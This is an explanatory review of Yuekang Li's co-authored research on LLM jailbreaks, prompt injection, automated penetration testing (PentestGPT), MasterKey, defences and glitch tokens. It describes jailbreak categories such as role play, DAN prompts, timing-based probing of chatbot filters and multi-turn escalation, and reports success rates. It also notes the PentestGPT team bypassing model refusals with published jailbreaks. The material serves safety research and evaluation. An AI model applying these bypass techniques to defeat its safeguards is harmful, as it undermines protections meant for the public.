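# Yuekang Li's empirical studies of LLM jailbreaks and prompt injection

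## Who is Yuekang Li, and what does his research test?

Yuekang Li is a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney who works on software testing and security. Since 2023 he has co-written studies on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies that provide these models build safeguards to stop them from producing some kinds of output, such as instructions for crimes. Several of the studies measure how often the safeguards fail, both in chatbots and in products that other companies build on the same models.

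Li earned his bachelor's degree in 2016 and his PhD in 2020, both at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. According to his web page, he became a research assistant professor in the Continental-NTU Corporate Lab in January 2021 and joined UNSW in August 2023. UNSW's most recent staff profile lists him as a Senior Lecturer with his own research team. He also holds an early-career award from the Australian Research Council for a project on explainable fuzz testing.

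### From fuzzing to chatbots

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, finds bugs by generating a large number of inputs, many of them malformed, feeding them to a program and watching for crashes or other failures. To test an image viewer, a fuzzer might damage a valid picture file in a hundred thousand slightly different ways. Many fuzzers also track which parts of the program's code each input reaches, and derive new inputs from those that reached code no earlier input had. A black-box fuzzer uses only the program's inputs and outputs.

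Most of Li's early work is of this kind. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists fuzzers he helped write for car networks, firmware and multithreaded programs. When he arrived in Sydney, UNSW's *CSE welcomes Dr Yuekang Li* (2023) credited his techniques with helping find hundreds of bugs in real software, including the code-hosting product Bitbucket. One of his fuzzers had just won a competition and US$11,337 from Google.

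These habits suit the testing of commercial chatbots. An outsider can send a chatbot text and read the reply but usually cannot see its code or the model's weights, so the testing has to be black-box. A chatbot can also refuse a question one day and answer it the next, so the tester must repeat each input. In a press release about MasterKey, a system from the same group that generates jailbreak prompts automatically, NTU Singapore (2023) described how the researchers inferred the chatbots' hidden defences by sending prompts and timing the responses. The researchers reported successful attacks to the companies, as people who find software bugs commonly do. Gelei Deng, a co-author, argued in the release for automation because testing by hand takes too much labour and may miss too much, which is also an argument for fuzzing.

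Failures are harder to identify in chatbots than in software that crashes. Somebody has to decide whether a chatbot's reply counts as a failure, and a reply can partly refuse a forbidden request, or comply with it and get everything wrong. Any success rate for jailbreaks therefore depends on the judge as well as on the chatbot. Li has since worked on this problem too. DBLP lists him as second author of a 2025 paper on grading jailbreaks by different criteria in different scenarios.

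Yi Liu or Deng, both doctoral students at NTU in 2023, is usually listed first on the early LLM studies. Li is listed fourth on the study of ChatGPT jailbreak prompts, third on MasterKey and HouYi (a study of attacks on applications built on LLMs), and fifth on PentestGPT, where a footnote names him as the corresponding author. On newer papers from Sydney he is often listed last, the position customarily given to a supervisor. NTU's press release on MasterKey quoted Yi Liu, Deng and Yang Liu, the professor who led the study, but not Li. He does not seem to have given interviews about this work, so his public views on it are those he has expressed jointly with his co-authors.

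### Four terms

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for film fans and wants to stop it from revealing endings. The company can use safety training, which means training the model on examples of polite refusals until the model itself declines to name the murderer. It can also add a content filter, a separate program that checks each question and reply and blocks any that contain the murderer's name. This filter is crude, but NTU Singapore describes developers using similar keyword lists.

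A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its provider forbids. In this example, it would be any wording of the question that makes the chatbot reveal the ending. The word is older than chatbots, and in computer security it means exploiting a flaw in a system to make it do something its developers deliberately ruled out.

A developer builds a translation app that puts the instruction "translate this into French" before whatever the customer types and sends both to a model. If a customer asks for a poem about cats and the app returns one, the customer's instruction has displaced the developer's. This is prompt injection, but it isn't a jailbreak, because no provider forbids poems about cats. When the instruction is in a web page or file that the model reads, and not typed by the user, the attack is called indirect prompt injection.

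In 2023 the distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection was less clear. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) defined jailbreaking as the use of prompt injection to get round a provider's safety features. Later writers use "jailbreak" for an input that makes a model break its provider's rules and "prompt injection" for one that overrides the developer's or user's instructions, though one input can do both.

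### PentestGPT, a study of capability

The same group also studied what LLMs can do for security testers. In a penetration test, an organisation has specialists attack its own systems to find weak points before criminals do. The testers survey and scan the target, assess the weaknesses they find and try to exploit them. They then check how far their new access reaches and write a report. People want to automate this work because it is slow and depends on experience.

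In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from 13 practice machines on HackTheBox and VulnHub, two training platforms that offer computers with deliberate security flaws. They divided the known route into each machine into steps, 182 in all, so that a model could earn credit for partial progress. Three certified testers independently worked through the machines to check the routes. The LLMs of the time could only write text, so a human expert ran every command a model proposed and reported the result to it. The experts were told to follow the model exactly, even when it was obviously wrong, but they could adjust a command that would have worked in an older version of a tool.

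Plain models were good at parts of the job, such as running a scanning tool, reading its output, or spotting a flaw in source code, but they lost track of the overall task. In the preprint of *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) sorted the causes of failure over 195 trials and found that lost context was the most common, with 74 cases. A model can take in only a fixed amount of text at once, and a single security tool may print thousands of words, so early findings dropped out of view. Even when the whole conversation fit, the models favoured the most recent text and kept working on one service long after an experienced tester would have moved on. On one machine, GPT-4 found a flaw in a file-upload service but never connected it with the web service next to it, which was necessary to break in.

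PentestGPT's answer was to divide the work among three separate sessions with a model, roughly as a human team does:

- The reasoning session plays team leader. It keeps a written tree of tasks, with the state of each, and picks the most promising one. After every update a check makes sure that only the outermost branches of the tree have changed, which guards against the model quietly rewriting its own history.
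- The generation session starts afresh for each task, expands it into steps and turns the steps into exact commands.
- The parsing session condenses long tool outputs and web pages before they reach the others.

A human still executed the commands. The published comparison came out as follows.

| System | Machines solved (of 13) | Steps completed (of 182) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 42 |
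| PentestGPT with GPT-3.5 | 2 | 50 |
| GPT-4 alone | 5 | 87 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-4 | 8 | 138 |

The abstract reports an increase of 228.6% over GPT-3.5. That figure compares 138 steps completed by the system using GPT-4 with 42 by plain GPT-3.5, so it combines the effects of the design and a much better model. When the model is held constant, the design added about 19% to GPT-3.5 and 59% to GPT-4. The GPT-4 gain is a little uncertain, since a table in the preprint lists 95 steps for plain GPT-4, which would reduce the gain to 45%. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning session's task tree. Without that session, the system completed 74 steps, fewer than GPT-4 alone, while removing the parsing session had a comparatively small effect.

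Deng and colleagues also tried ten machines then in live use on HackTheBox, with five attempts at each, and counted a machine as solved if one attempt in five succeeded. By the rows of their results table, PentestGPT solved five machines and succeeded in 17 of 50 attempts, for 131.50 dollars in model fees. (Elsewhere in the same paper the number of machines is four, or six.)

There are two reasons to doubt these results. First, the models may have read published solutions to the benchmark machines during training. Deng and colleagues chose machines released after 2021 and asked the models whether they knew them, but a model's answer to that question is weak evidence. Second, the people using the tool may have contributed their own skill. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024), an outside study, cited a public demonstration in which the PentestGPT author took some steps independently,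 and concluded that human skill had contributed to an unknown extent. This criticism applies more to the tool as people used it than to the benchmark, where the experts had to follow instructions.

### What became of it

PentestGPT is now outdated as a measure of what AI can do, partly because of its makers' own later work. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), with Li as third author, compared five systems on older and newer models and found that the differences between them shrank with the newer models. On 104 web-security tasks, the five systems scored between 27% and 39% with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The paper describes many of the earlier techniques, including PentestGPT's summarising, as "workarounds for 2023-era model limitations". Their data support this, since GPT-5.2 with little more than a command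 line solved 8 of the original 13 machines, the same number as it solved with the 2023 design.

What remained, they argued, was a problem of judgement: the systems could not tell early enough whether a line of attack was worth pursuing. Their second version therefore gives each line a difficulty score,

D = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S),

where H is the estimated number of steps left, scaled against the other lines, E the confidence in the evidence so far, C the share of the context window already used, and S the success rate on that line. All four run from 0 to 1. A high score sends the system back to gather information, a low one lets it proceed, and a line that stays above 0.8 after three attempts gets dropped. This version solved 12 of the 13 machines and, at its best, 91% of the web tasks. In a live HackTheBox contest in 2025 it solved 10 of 13 new machines and placed in the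 top 100 of 8,036 participants.

Other systems have also outperformed the original PentestGPT. Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *APT-Agent* (this Li is William Guanting Li of the University of Queensland), reported a success rate of 84.29% for their system and 18.57% for PentestGPT under matched conditions. According to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026), the current version of PentestGPT works without a human by using the coding agents Claude Code or Codex, and keeps the three-session design as a legacy mode.

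In their February 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues still judged fully autonomous penetration testing "distant". Ten months later, that looks too cautious. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of security tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and noted that the newest models were already ahead of that trend. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges at the time, which were small, undefended simulations of company networks.

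AISI then built harder ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars in computing. It also lists reasons not to equate the range with a real company: no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. Defenders can use the same skill. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI describes having frontier models search its own cloud systems for mistakes.

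AISI ran the Zero Energy test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The public gets the same models with the safeguards on, so the reliability of those safeguards now matters a good deal. The PentestGPT team faced the same obstacle in 2023, when some models refused to produce hacking content, and got past it with jailbreak techniques that had already been published.

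## How often did public jailbreak prompts work on ChatGPT in 2023?

In early 2023, people often posted prompts online that got past ChatGPT's safeguards, for others to copy. Liu and colleagues tested 78 of these prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models then behind ChatGPT, in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, released on May 23. GPT-3.5 gave a forbidden answer in 87.2% of attempts and GPT-4 in 74.6%. Both figures overstate the prompts' effect, because the models answered a quarter of the questions even without a jailbreak prompt. Excluding those questions, the rates are about 83% and 66%.

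### How the test worked

The prompts came from Jailbreak Chat, a website that claimed to have the largest collection of ChatGPT jailbreaks on the internet. Each prompt was a template with a gap for the user's question. The authors took eight categories of forbidden use from OpenAI's usage policy and wrote five questions for each. They put every question into every prompt and sent each combination to each model five times, since a chatbot's answers vary:

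78 prompts × 40 questions × 5 rounds × 2 models = 31,200 queries

Three authors judged the answers by hand. For comparison, the team also asked GPT-4 each of the 40 questions five times without a jailbreak prompt. The queries cost $402.21, which suggests the team used OpenAI's paid API rather than the ChatGPT website. If so, the test did not cover any extra filters on the website.

Three authors separately sorted the prompts using eight patterns from an online guide, then compared their results and revised the list. The final list has ten patterns in three types. A prompt can belong to several types, so the types' shares add up to more than 100%.

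- **Pretending** (97.44%) keeps the question but places it in an invented situation. The model plays a character, takes on some responsibility or takes part in a supposed research experiment.
- **Privilege escalation** (17.96%) tries to remove the restrictions altogether. The prompt appeals to a superior model, claims an administrator's rights or has the model simulate being jailbroken.
- **Attention shifting** (6.41%) turns the question into another task: continuing a text, reasoning through a problem, working out what a program would do, or translating.

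Role play appears in 70 of the 78 prompts. The authors say pretending is common because the writer only has to change the setting, while the other types take some technical knowledge.

### What the models answered

| Category | GPT-3.5, jailbreak prompts | GPT-4, jailbreak prompts | GPT-4, plain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 87.7% | 76.5% | 0 of 25 |
| Privacy violations | 86.4% | 70.1% | 1 of 25 |
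| Illegal activities | 86.3% | 69.6% | 0 of 25 |
| Adult content | 84.5% | 69.4% | 5 of 25 |
| Unqualified legal, medical or financial advice | 79.3% | 65.9% | 1 of 25 |
| Harmful content | 73.4% | 45.2% | 1 of 25 |
| Political campaigning | 100% | 100% | 25 of 25 |
| High-risk government decisions | 100% | 100% | 25 of 25 |
| All eight | 87.2% | 74.6% | 58 of 200 |
| The first six | 82.9% | 66.1% | 8 of 150 |

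The paper's text mistakenly gives 87.20% as the success rate on GPT-4. That is the rate for GPT-3.5 (13,603 of 15,600 queries), and GPT-4's is 74.6% (11,638 of 15,600). The introduction has a third figure, 86.3%, which matches neither model's rate nor the average of the two. The study's tables are the better source for citations.

Neither model ever refused a question about political campaigning or government decisions. Liu and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had banned these uses without enforcing the ban, but the questions may also have been harmless. One was how best to reach young voters, and another was how police can get information from suspects without violating their constitutional rights. The policy, as Liu and colleagues summarise it, bans things like mass-producing campaign material and using models in law-enforcement decisions, and an ordinary answer to either question would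 involve neither. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the same weakness in another group's comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. They judged that answering one of its ten "political" questions would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

Either way, nobody needed a jailbreak to get these answers, so they should not count as jailbreak successes. Leaving out those two categories lowers the success rates but makes the effect of the prompts look larger. GPT-4's rate rises from 29% with plain questions to 74.6% with jailbreak prompts over all eight categories, and from 5.3% to 66.1% over the remaining six. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, the July 2024 revision of the study by Liu, Deng and colleagues, adds the plain-question figure for GPT-3.5, which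 is 28 of 150, or 18.7%. So both models had working safeguards against direct questions. The researchers found none in Meta's LLaMA, and every attempt on it in a small pilot succeeded.

GPT-4 resisted jailbreak prompts better than GPT-3.5 in all six categories, and it improved most on harmful content, which includes harassment, hate and violence. Li and colleagues guess that OpenAI's defences depend on understanding what a text means, which GPT-4 does better, but they could not check this from outside the company.

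They also tested four versions of a prompt known as DAN ("Do Anything Now"). Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, 7.0 in 196, 8.6 in 197 and 9.0 in all 200. Fifty of each 200 attempts concerned two categories that the models always answered. Without those, version 5.0 succeeded in 43 of 150. They attribute the increase to OpenAI having begun to block the older versions and users having written new ones to get round the block. That is plausible, but the later versions may have been better written from the start. Versions 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6 all carry the same creation date, so the figures are weak evidence of change over time.

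Finally, the authors compared the strength of the safeguards with the penalties in US law and found that the two did not match. Fraud, for which they list up to 30 years in prison, was the easiest of the six categories to get answers on. Harmful content was the hardest, and they list only civil penalties for it. They call the comparison preliminary and note that they are not lawyers. It is weak evidence, because their category of harmful content runs from harassment to the exploitation of children, and the statute they cite for it, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, is best known for protecting websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

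### Weak points in the data

The study's ranking of the ten patterns is its least reliable part. Simulated jailbreaking came first with 93.5% and program execution last with 69.0%, but each appears in only two prompts, which gives 50 attempts per category. Three other patterns also have two prompts, and translation has one, so a single badly written prompt could have put a pattern at the bottom.

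The counts in the table behind the ranking also match neither GPT-3.5's results nor GPT-4's, although the table contains one model's worth of queries. For harmful content, it lists 1,393 forbidden answers to the role-play prompts, but GPT-4 gave only 882 to all 78 prompts. For unqualified advice, it lists 1,284 for the role-play prompts, and the other eight prompts could add at most 200. That makes at most 1,484, but GPT-3.5 gave 1,546.

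The ranking also changed when Liu and colleagues repeated the test on newer versions of the models. Simulated jailbreaking came last on GPT-4, with a 19% success rate. The overall success rate fell to 53.08% on GPT-3.5 and 30.20% on GPT-4, partly because the newer models had begun to refuse the plain political questions.

The choice of prompts also affects the rates. All 78 came from one site that collects jailbreaks, and people post a jailbreak because it worked for them. The authors thought that other prompts on the internet were fairly similar, but they did not test any. Their rates therefore apply to someone copying a known jailbreak, as anybody could in 2023, and don't measure how likely a person was to invent one.

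### What counts as a success?

The judges counted an answer as a success if it contained forbidden content. In the 2024 version, the authors add that they looked only for a coherent response and did not assess whether it was accurate or feasible. Fluent instructions therefore counted as a success even if they could never work.

This rule is reasonable for a company checking its own safeguards, because the model should have refused and didn't. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, accept it for requests such as how to make a chemical weapon, where any answer is a failure. But it is a poor way to estimate how much help a criminal would get, and later researchers have shown that a stricter rule can change the numbers enormously.

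Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models and graded the answers in several ways. One kind translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under the crudest grading, which passes any reply without a stock refusal phrase, but in only 4 (2.7%) under a stricter method in which a second model scores how specific and convincing the answer is. The researchers reviewed 50 replies from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Human judges would be very unlikely to count those as successes, so the 2023 figures are probably not inflated nearly this much.

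The stricter grading follows *StrongREJECT*, an early attempt to exclude empty answers. Under the rubric of *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), an answer with no specific information that would help the user counts as a refusal. An answer can be specific and still be wrong, however, and few researchers are in a position to mark instructions for a bomb. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, jailbreaking them and marking the answers. Their measure is

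jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B,

where B is the original model's accuracy and J the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. In maths the tax reached 92% for methods in which another model rewrites the request. It was close to zero for a method that fills the prompt with sample conversations. A jailbreak may thus cost an attacker nearly all of the model's ability or almost none of it. None of the eight methods relied on public prompts of the 2023 kind, so where those would fall is unknown.

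Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *JADES*. Their system splits a forbidden question into at most five weighted parts, scores the answer on each part and adds up the scores. When they regraded one well-known attack on GPT-3.5, its success rate fell from 93% to 69%. For every attack, at most a quarter of the answers that still passed were full successes, and the rest were partial. They tested the system on human-labelled answers, some of which were obtained with prompts from Jailbreak Chat, the source of the 2023 prompts.

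Newer graders also check the facts. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) tests whether an answer is accurate and has substance, rather than whether it is harmful. Wu and colleagues check each step of an answer against web searches and assess whether the steps are in a workable order. They rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the "successes" they sampled from three public benchmarks, but none from a fourth, which was built for JADES. The samples were small (49 to 77 answers). The method also passed 42.2% of 154 answers that models had deliberately made subtly wrong, though five other graders passed more, between 57% and 96%.

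*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six such graders with human labels on two sets of answers. JADES had the highest agreement on both, at 92.3% and 95.2%. On the harder set, which has no refusals, about a third of the answers that the JailbreakBench grader marked as successes were failures according to the human labels.

Such errors can distort comparisons between models. If α is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that a grader recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate is on average tα + f(1 − α). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, jailbreaks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. If it mostly misses successes on one model and mostly counts failures as successes on the other, the measured rates could be 46% and 60%.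 Liu and colleagues do not report how often their three judges agreed, so it is hard to say whether judging contributed to the 17-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Repeated tries also raise the chance of success. The 2023 study reports that GPT-4 would occasionally answer a forbidden question after being asked repeatedly. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% after 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 plain requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 100 times each. Every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase, and half got at least one that the stricter grader passed. The 2023 study counts every query separately, so repetition does not inflate its rates. But an attacker needs only one success, so someone willing to ask five times had better odds than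 the published rates.

### The defences the authors proposed

Liu and colleagues suggested defences at three points. A provider can retrain the model to connect jailbreak prompts with the forbidden answers they lead to. The provider can also use a detector to block prompts that follow known patterns before they reach the model. Finally, it can check the model's answers and block any that contain forbidden content before the user sees them.

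They tested none of these defences. They report that users rewrote the DAN prompts once OpenAI had learned to block them, which is a reason to doubt the detector. A check on answers does not depend on how the attacker words the prompt, but it has to recognise a forbidden answer while the user waits, and the graders already have trouble recognising one.

The authors also wanted OpenAI to revise its content rules regularly, based on expert advice and changes in the law. For future testing, they proposed breaking jailbreak prompts into components and altering these automatically to produce new variants, much as a fuzzer alters its inputs.

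## What did MasterKey show about chatbot safeguards, and have later ones held?

In *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a system that tests chatbots by writing jailbreak prompts automatically. Its prompts got forbidden answers out of Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had resisted almost every known jailbreak prompt. The best safeguards have since become much harder to break. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, an expert broke one model's safeguards in ten minutes but needed more than seven hours for a model released six months later. However, some leading models of 2026 were still easy to jailbreak.

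### Known prompts on four chatbots

The MasterKey team began with prompts that already existed. They collected 85, from the Jailbreak Chat website and earlier research, and wrote five questions for each of four categories that all the providers banned: illegal uses, harmful content, privacy violations and adult content. They put every question into every prompt ten times on each of four chatbots:

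85 prompts × 20 questions × 10 rounds × 4 chatbots = 68,000 queries

The researchers judged the answers by hand and, as in the May 2023 study, did not check whether forbidden answers were accurate. The query success rate (the share of all queries that succeeded) was 21.12% on GPT-3.5, 7.13% on GPT-4, 0.40% on Bard and 0.63% on Bing Chat. Most of the prompts were written for ChatGPT. The team replaced its name with that of the chatbot under test, but this hardly adapts a prompt to a different model, so Bard and Bing Chat may have looked more resistant to jailbreaks than they were.

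The counts in the results table imply 1,700 attempts per chatbot and category, or 27,200 in all, but the stated design calls for 4,250 and 68,000. The percentages are probably sound, since a later table in the paper has nearly the same ones for the original prompts.

These rates are far below those of May 2023, when similar prompts succeeded in 87.2% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 74.6% on GPT-4. The choice of categories explains little of the gap, because the May rates still average about 83% and 64% in the four categories that both studies cover.

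Updates to the models are a more likely cause, because Liu and colleagues' rates fell sharply when they repeated their test on newer versions. The interface may also matter, because Deng and colleagues tested the chatbot services together with any extra filters, which the May study probably did not cover. But a rate near 21% is possible without such filters. In *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran 77 of the May prompts on a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, apparently through the programming interface, and 21.6% of the queries succeeded. Neither of the 2023 papers isolates the cause, and different questions or stricter judges could also have lowered the rates.

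### What the response times suggested

Bard and Bing Chat did not explain their refusals, and their makers had not published how the defences worked. Deng and colleagues therefore timed the replies, borrowing from web security, where testers can learn about a hidden database from how long a site takes to respond. A chatbot writes its reply piece by piece, so the time before a refusal roughly indicates how much it had written when it stopped.

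Deng and colleagues concluded from response times that Bard and Bing Chat both checked the output while the model was writing it and apparently did not check the input. If the services had screened the input first, a forbidden request anywhere in the message should have brought a quick refusal. But when the forbidden request came after an ordinary one, Bard took 10.1 seconds on average, about as long as for a wholly ordinary message (10.5 seconds). When the forbidden request came first, Bard took 1.3 seconds. Bing Chat took 21.6, 20.2 and 4.9 seconds in the same three cases.

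The quick refusals do not prove that there was a separate filter, because a model that declines by itself also replies briefly. Better evidence is that replies tended to stop at about the point where a banned word appeared, which suggests that the services matched words as well as assessing meaning. The test would have missed an input check if the service let the model go on writing anyway. The authors mention this possibility but consider such a design wasteful, and they describe their account of the defences as an approximation.

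### How well the new prompts worked

The team then trained an open model on earlier jailbreak prompts to write new ones, and some of these passed the checks on all four chatbots. For comparison, they had models without this training, including GPT-4, rewrite the same 85 prompts. The table gives the query success rates, averaged over the four categories.

| Chatbot | Known prompts | Rewritten by GPT-4 | Written by MasterKey |
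|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.1% | 32.7% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4 | 7.1% | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Bard | 0.4% | 2.1% | 14.5% |
| Bing Chat | 0.6% | 1.5% | 13.6% |
| Average | 7.3% | 11.5% | 21.6% |

The average success rate of 21.58% describes none of the four chatbots well, since GPT-3.5 contributes half of it and the other three are all near 14%. The more than twentyfold rise in the success rate on Bard and Bing Chat is more important. Both had blocked nearly all known prompts, but this did little to predict how they would handle new ones.

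Only 26.05% of MasterKey's prompts ever worked. If the authors averaged this figure and the overall query success rate in the same way, a prompt that worked did so in about 83% of its queries. An attacker therefore needs to find or be given only one good prompt. The team also tested 20 translated prompts on Ernie, a Chinese chatbot from Baidu, with a success rate of 6.45%. They kept this test small because Ernie suspends accounts after repeated attempts.

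Deng and colleagues reported the jailbreaks to the providers and withheld the prompts that worked. They recommended more safety training, screening both input and output, filters that consider context, not just keywords, and automated stress tests. They did not test any of these measures.

### Do added defences help?

Xu and colleagues, including Li, tested seven defences built by other researchers and companies. They first ran nine kinds of attack on GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, using 60 forbidden questions. A trained classifier graded the 199,427 responses with 92% accuracy against human labels.

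They counted success both per query and per question. The May 2023 prompts succeeded in only 21.6% of queries on GPT-3.5, but each of the 60 questions got a forbidden answer at least once.

The same prompts succeeded in 3.3% of queries on Llama 2 and 57.0% on Vicuna, although Vicuna is a version of Llama that other developers trained further. Xu and colleagues attribute Llama 2's lower rate to its original safety training. If they are right, the further training removed much of the protection.

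To test the defences, they replayed the attacks that had succeeded and added 805 harmless prompts, to see whether a defence also blocked ordinary users. These are the results on GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak column averaged over the types of attack:

| Defence | Jailbreaks it let through | Harmless prompts it let through |
|---|---|---|
| Bergeron (a second model looks for danger) | 16.9% | 98.6% |
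| RA-LLM (checks altered copies of the prompt) | 48.0% | 83.4% |
| LLM Guard (open-source filter) | 64.5% | 98.9% |
| SmoothLLM (checks altered copies of the prompt) | 64.6% | 94.2% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 92.6% | 99.9% |

Another defence, Aegis, blocked every jailbreak but also all 805 harmless prompts. Bergeron was clearly the best, though it let through 29.1% of jailbreaks on Vicuna and costs more to run because it needs a second model. All these figures probably overstate how well the defences work, because the attacks were designed for undefended models, and an attacker who knows about a defence can adapt to it.

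Input formatting also affects how often an attack succeeds. When Xu and colleagues varied the markers around otherwise identical prompts, the success rate on Llama 2 ranged from 2.8% to 13.9%. Formatting differences alone could easily lead two research groups to report different rates for the same attack on the same model.

### Glitch tokens

Small details of a text can also make a model malfunction when nobody is attacking it. Before an LLM processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or symbols. A glitch token is one that makes the model behave abnormally. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Yuxi Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), whose eighth author is Yuekang Li, gives an example involving the game studio Nitrome. An older OpenAI model, Text-Davinci-003, answered a question about the studio correctly. When the user left out a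 space and wrote "TheNitrome", the tokenizer treated this as a single token, and the model gave an answer about curry.

To find such tokens, the researchers gave models three simple tasks for each token: repeat it, spell it out and count its characters. With a score of 1 for each task passed and 0 for each failed, the glitch score is

C = −(repetition + spelling + length),

and a token counts as a glitch token if C is at least −2, which means that the model failed at least one task. Among 182,517 tokens from three tokenizers, tested on seven models, they found 7,895. This is a broad definition. It includes "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 misspelled, along with tokens that derail a model completely.

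The authors sorted the tokens into five types:

- **Word tokens** are ordinary words run together, such as "ByPrimaryKey".
- **Letter tokens** are letters that form no word, such as "davidjl".
- **Character tokens** contain no letters, only punctuation and other symbols.
- **Letter-character tokens** mix letters with symbols.
- **Special tokens** contain characters outside the basic English set, such as the é in "réalis".

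Character tokens made up 47.6% of the glitch tokens in GPT-4, while special tokens were the largest group in the four models that used Llama's tokenizer. Given a glitch token, the models misspelled it, declined the task, gave an unrelated answer, repeated the question or produced random characters. On average, glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the text in three public data sets.

Testing a whole vocabulary took about six hours per model. GlitchHunter, the authors' detection tool, saves time because glitch tokens tend to lie close together in the model's internal numerical representation. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the resulting network into clusters and tests 5% of the tokens in each. It then discards the clusters where it found no glitch tokens and repeats the process until none are left to discard. On eight open models, 99.44% of the tokens it reported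 were real glitch tokens (its precision), and it found 63.20% of all glitch tokens (its recall). The authors give an average time of about 73 minutes, but their figures for the eight models average 83.

A glitch token is a reliability defect, not in itself a jailbreak. The model fails at a permitted task, such as repeating a word, and the user gains no access to forbidden information. Li and colleagues did find one string to which Text-Davinci-003 replied with an insult, but the user had not asked for one. They warn that attackers might exploit glitch tokens, but did not test such an attack. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that splits the affected text into different tokens and leaves the model unchanged.

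### Attacks that take several turns

Each attack in MasterKey used a single message. *TombRaider* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2025, with Yuekang Li as corresponding author) spreads the request over a conversation in which a pair of AI agents questions the target model, starting from harmless topics such as history. Within five rounds, the agents got harmful answers in 98.9% of cases on GPT-4o, 94.1% on Llama 3.2 and 100% on Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. Two simple defences, a reminder to behave responsibly and examples of refusals, reduced the rates to between 55.4% and 93.0%.

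These rates are not comparable with MasterKey's 21.58%, because a whole conversation counts as one attempt. The samples also seem small, since most of the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 cases per category. The categories include financial advice and legal opinions as well as malware and fraud. Two of the project's researchers judged the answers and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement).

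Ding and colleagues also report that TombRaider beat four earlier methods by a wide margin, but at least one comparison may be unfair. They describe one of those methods, PAIR, as a set of fixed templates and measured a success rate of 8.6% on GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues describe PAIR as revising its prompts after feedback. In their tests on GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 80% of questions with up to 75 steps per question.

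The study makes a stronger case that safeguards relied too much on judging each message in isolation. When the researchers removed the phrases that tied each question to the previous answers, GPT-4o refused 57.9% of the time and Claude 3.5 refused 49.1% of the time. They recommend safeguards that take the whole conversation into account.

### How hard is a jailbreak in 2026?

Testers of the newest models now often measure how much work it takes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many forbidden requests. This is a better measure than an average over prompts, because an attacker needs only one reusable jailbreak.

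AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by the end of 2025. It compared two models, both strong for their time, on requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Jailbreaking the first took ten minutes and used a publicly known weakness, while the second took seven hours and required a new attack. AISI attributes the progress to better safety training, monitors that check conversations as they happen, and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Answers obtained through a jailbreak were still nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

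Other subjects had less protection. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that December, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team (the staff who play the attacker), said jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Protection for other subjects may be improving, as The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) that the same team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT.

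Safeguards do not automatically improve as models become more capable, and the effort a company puts into its defences matters more than capability. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

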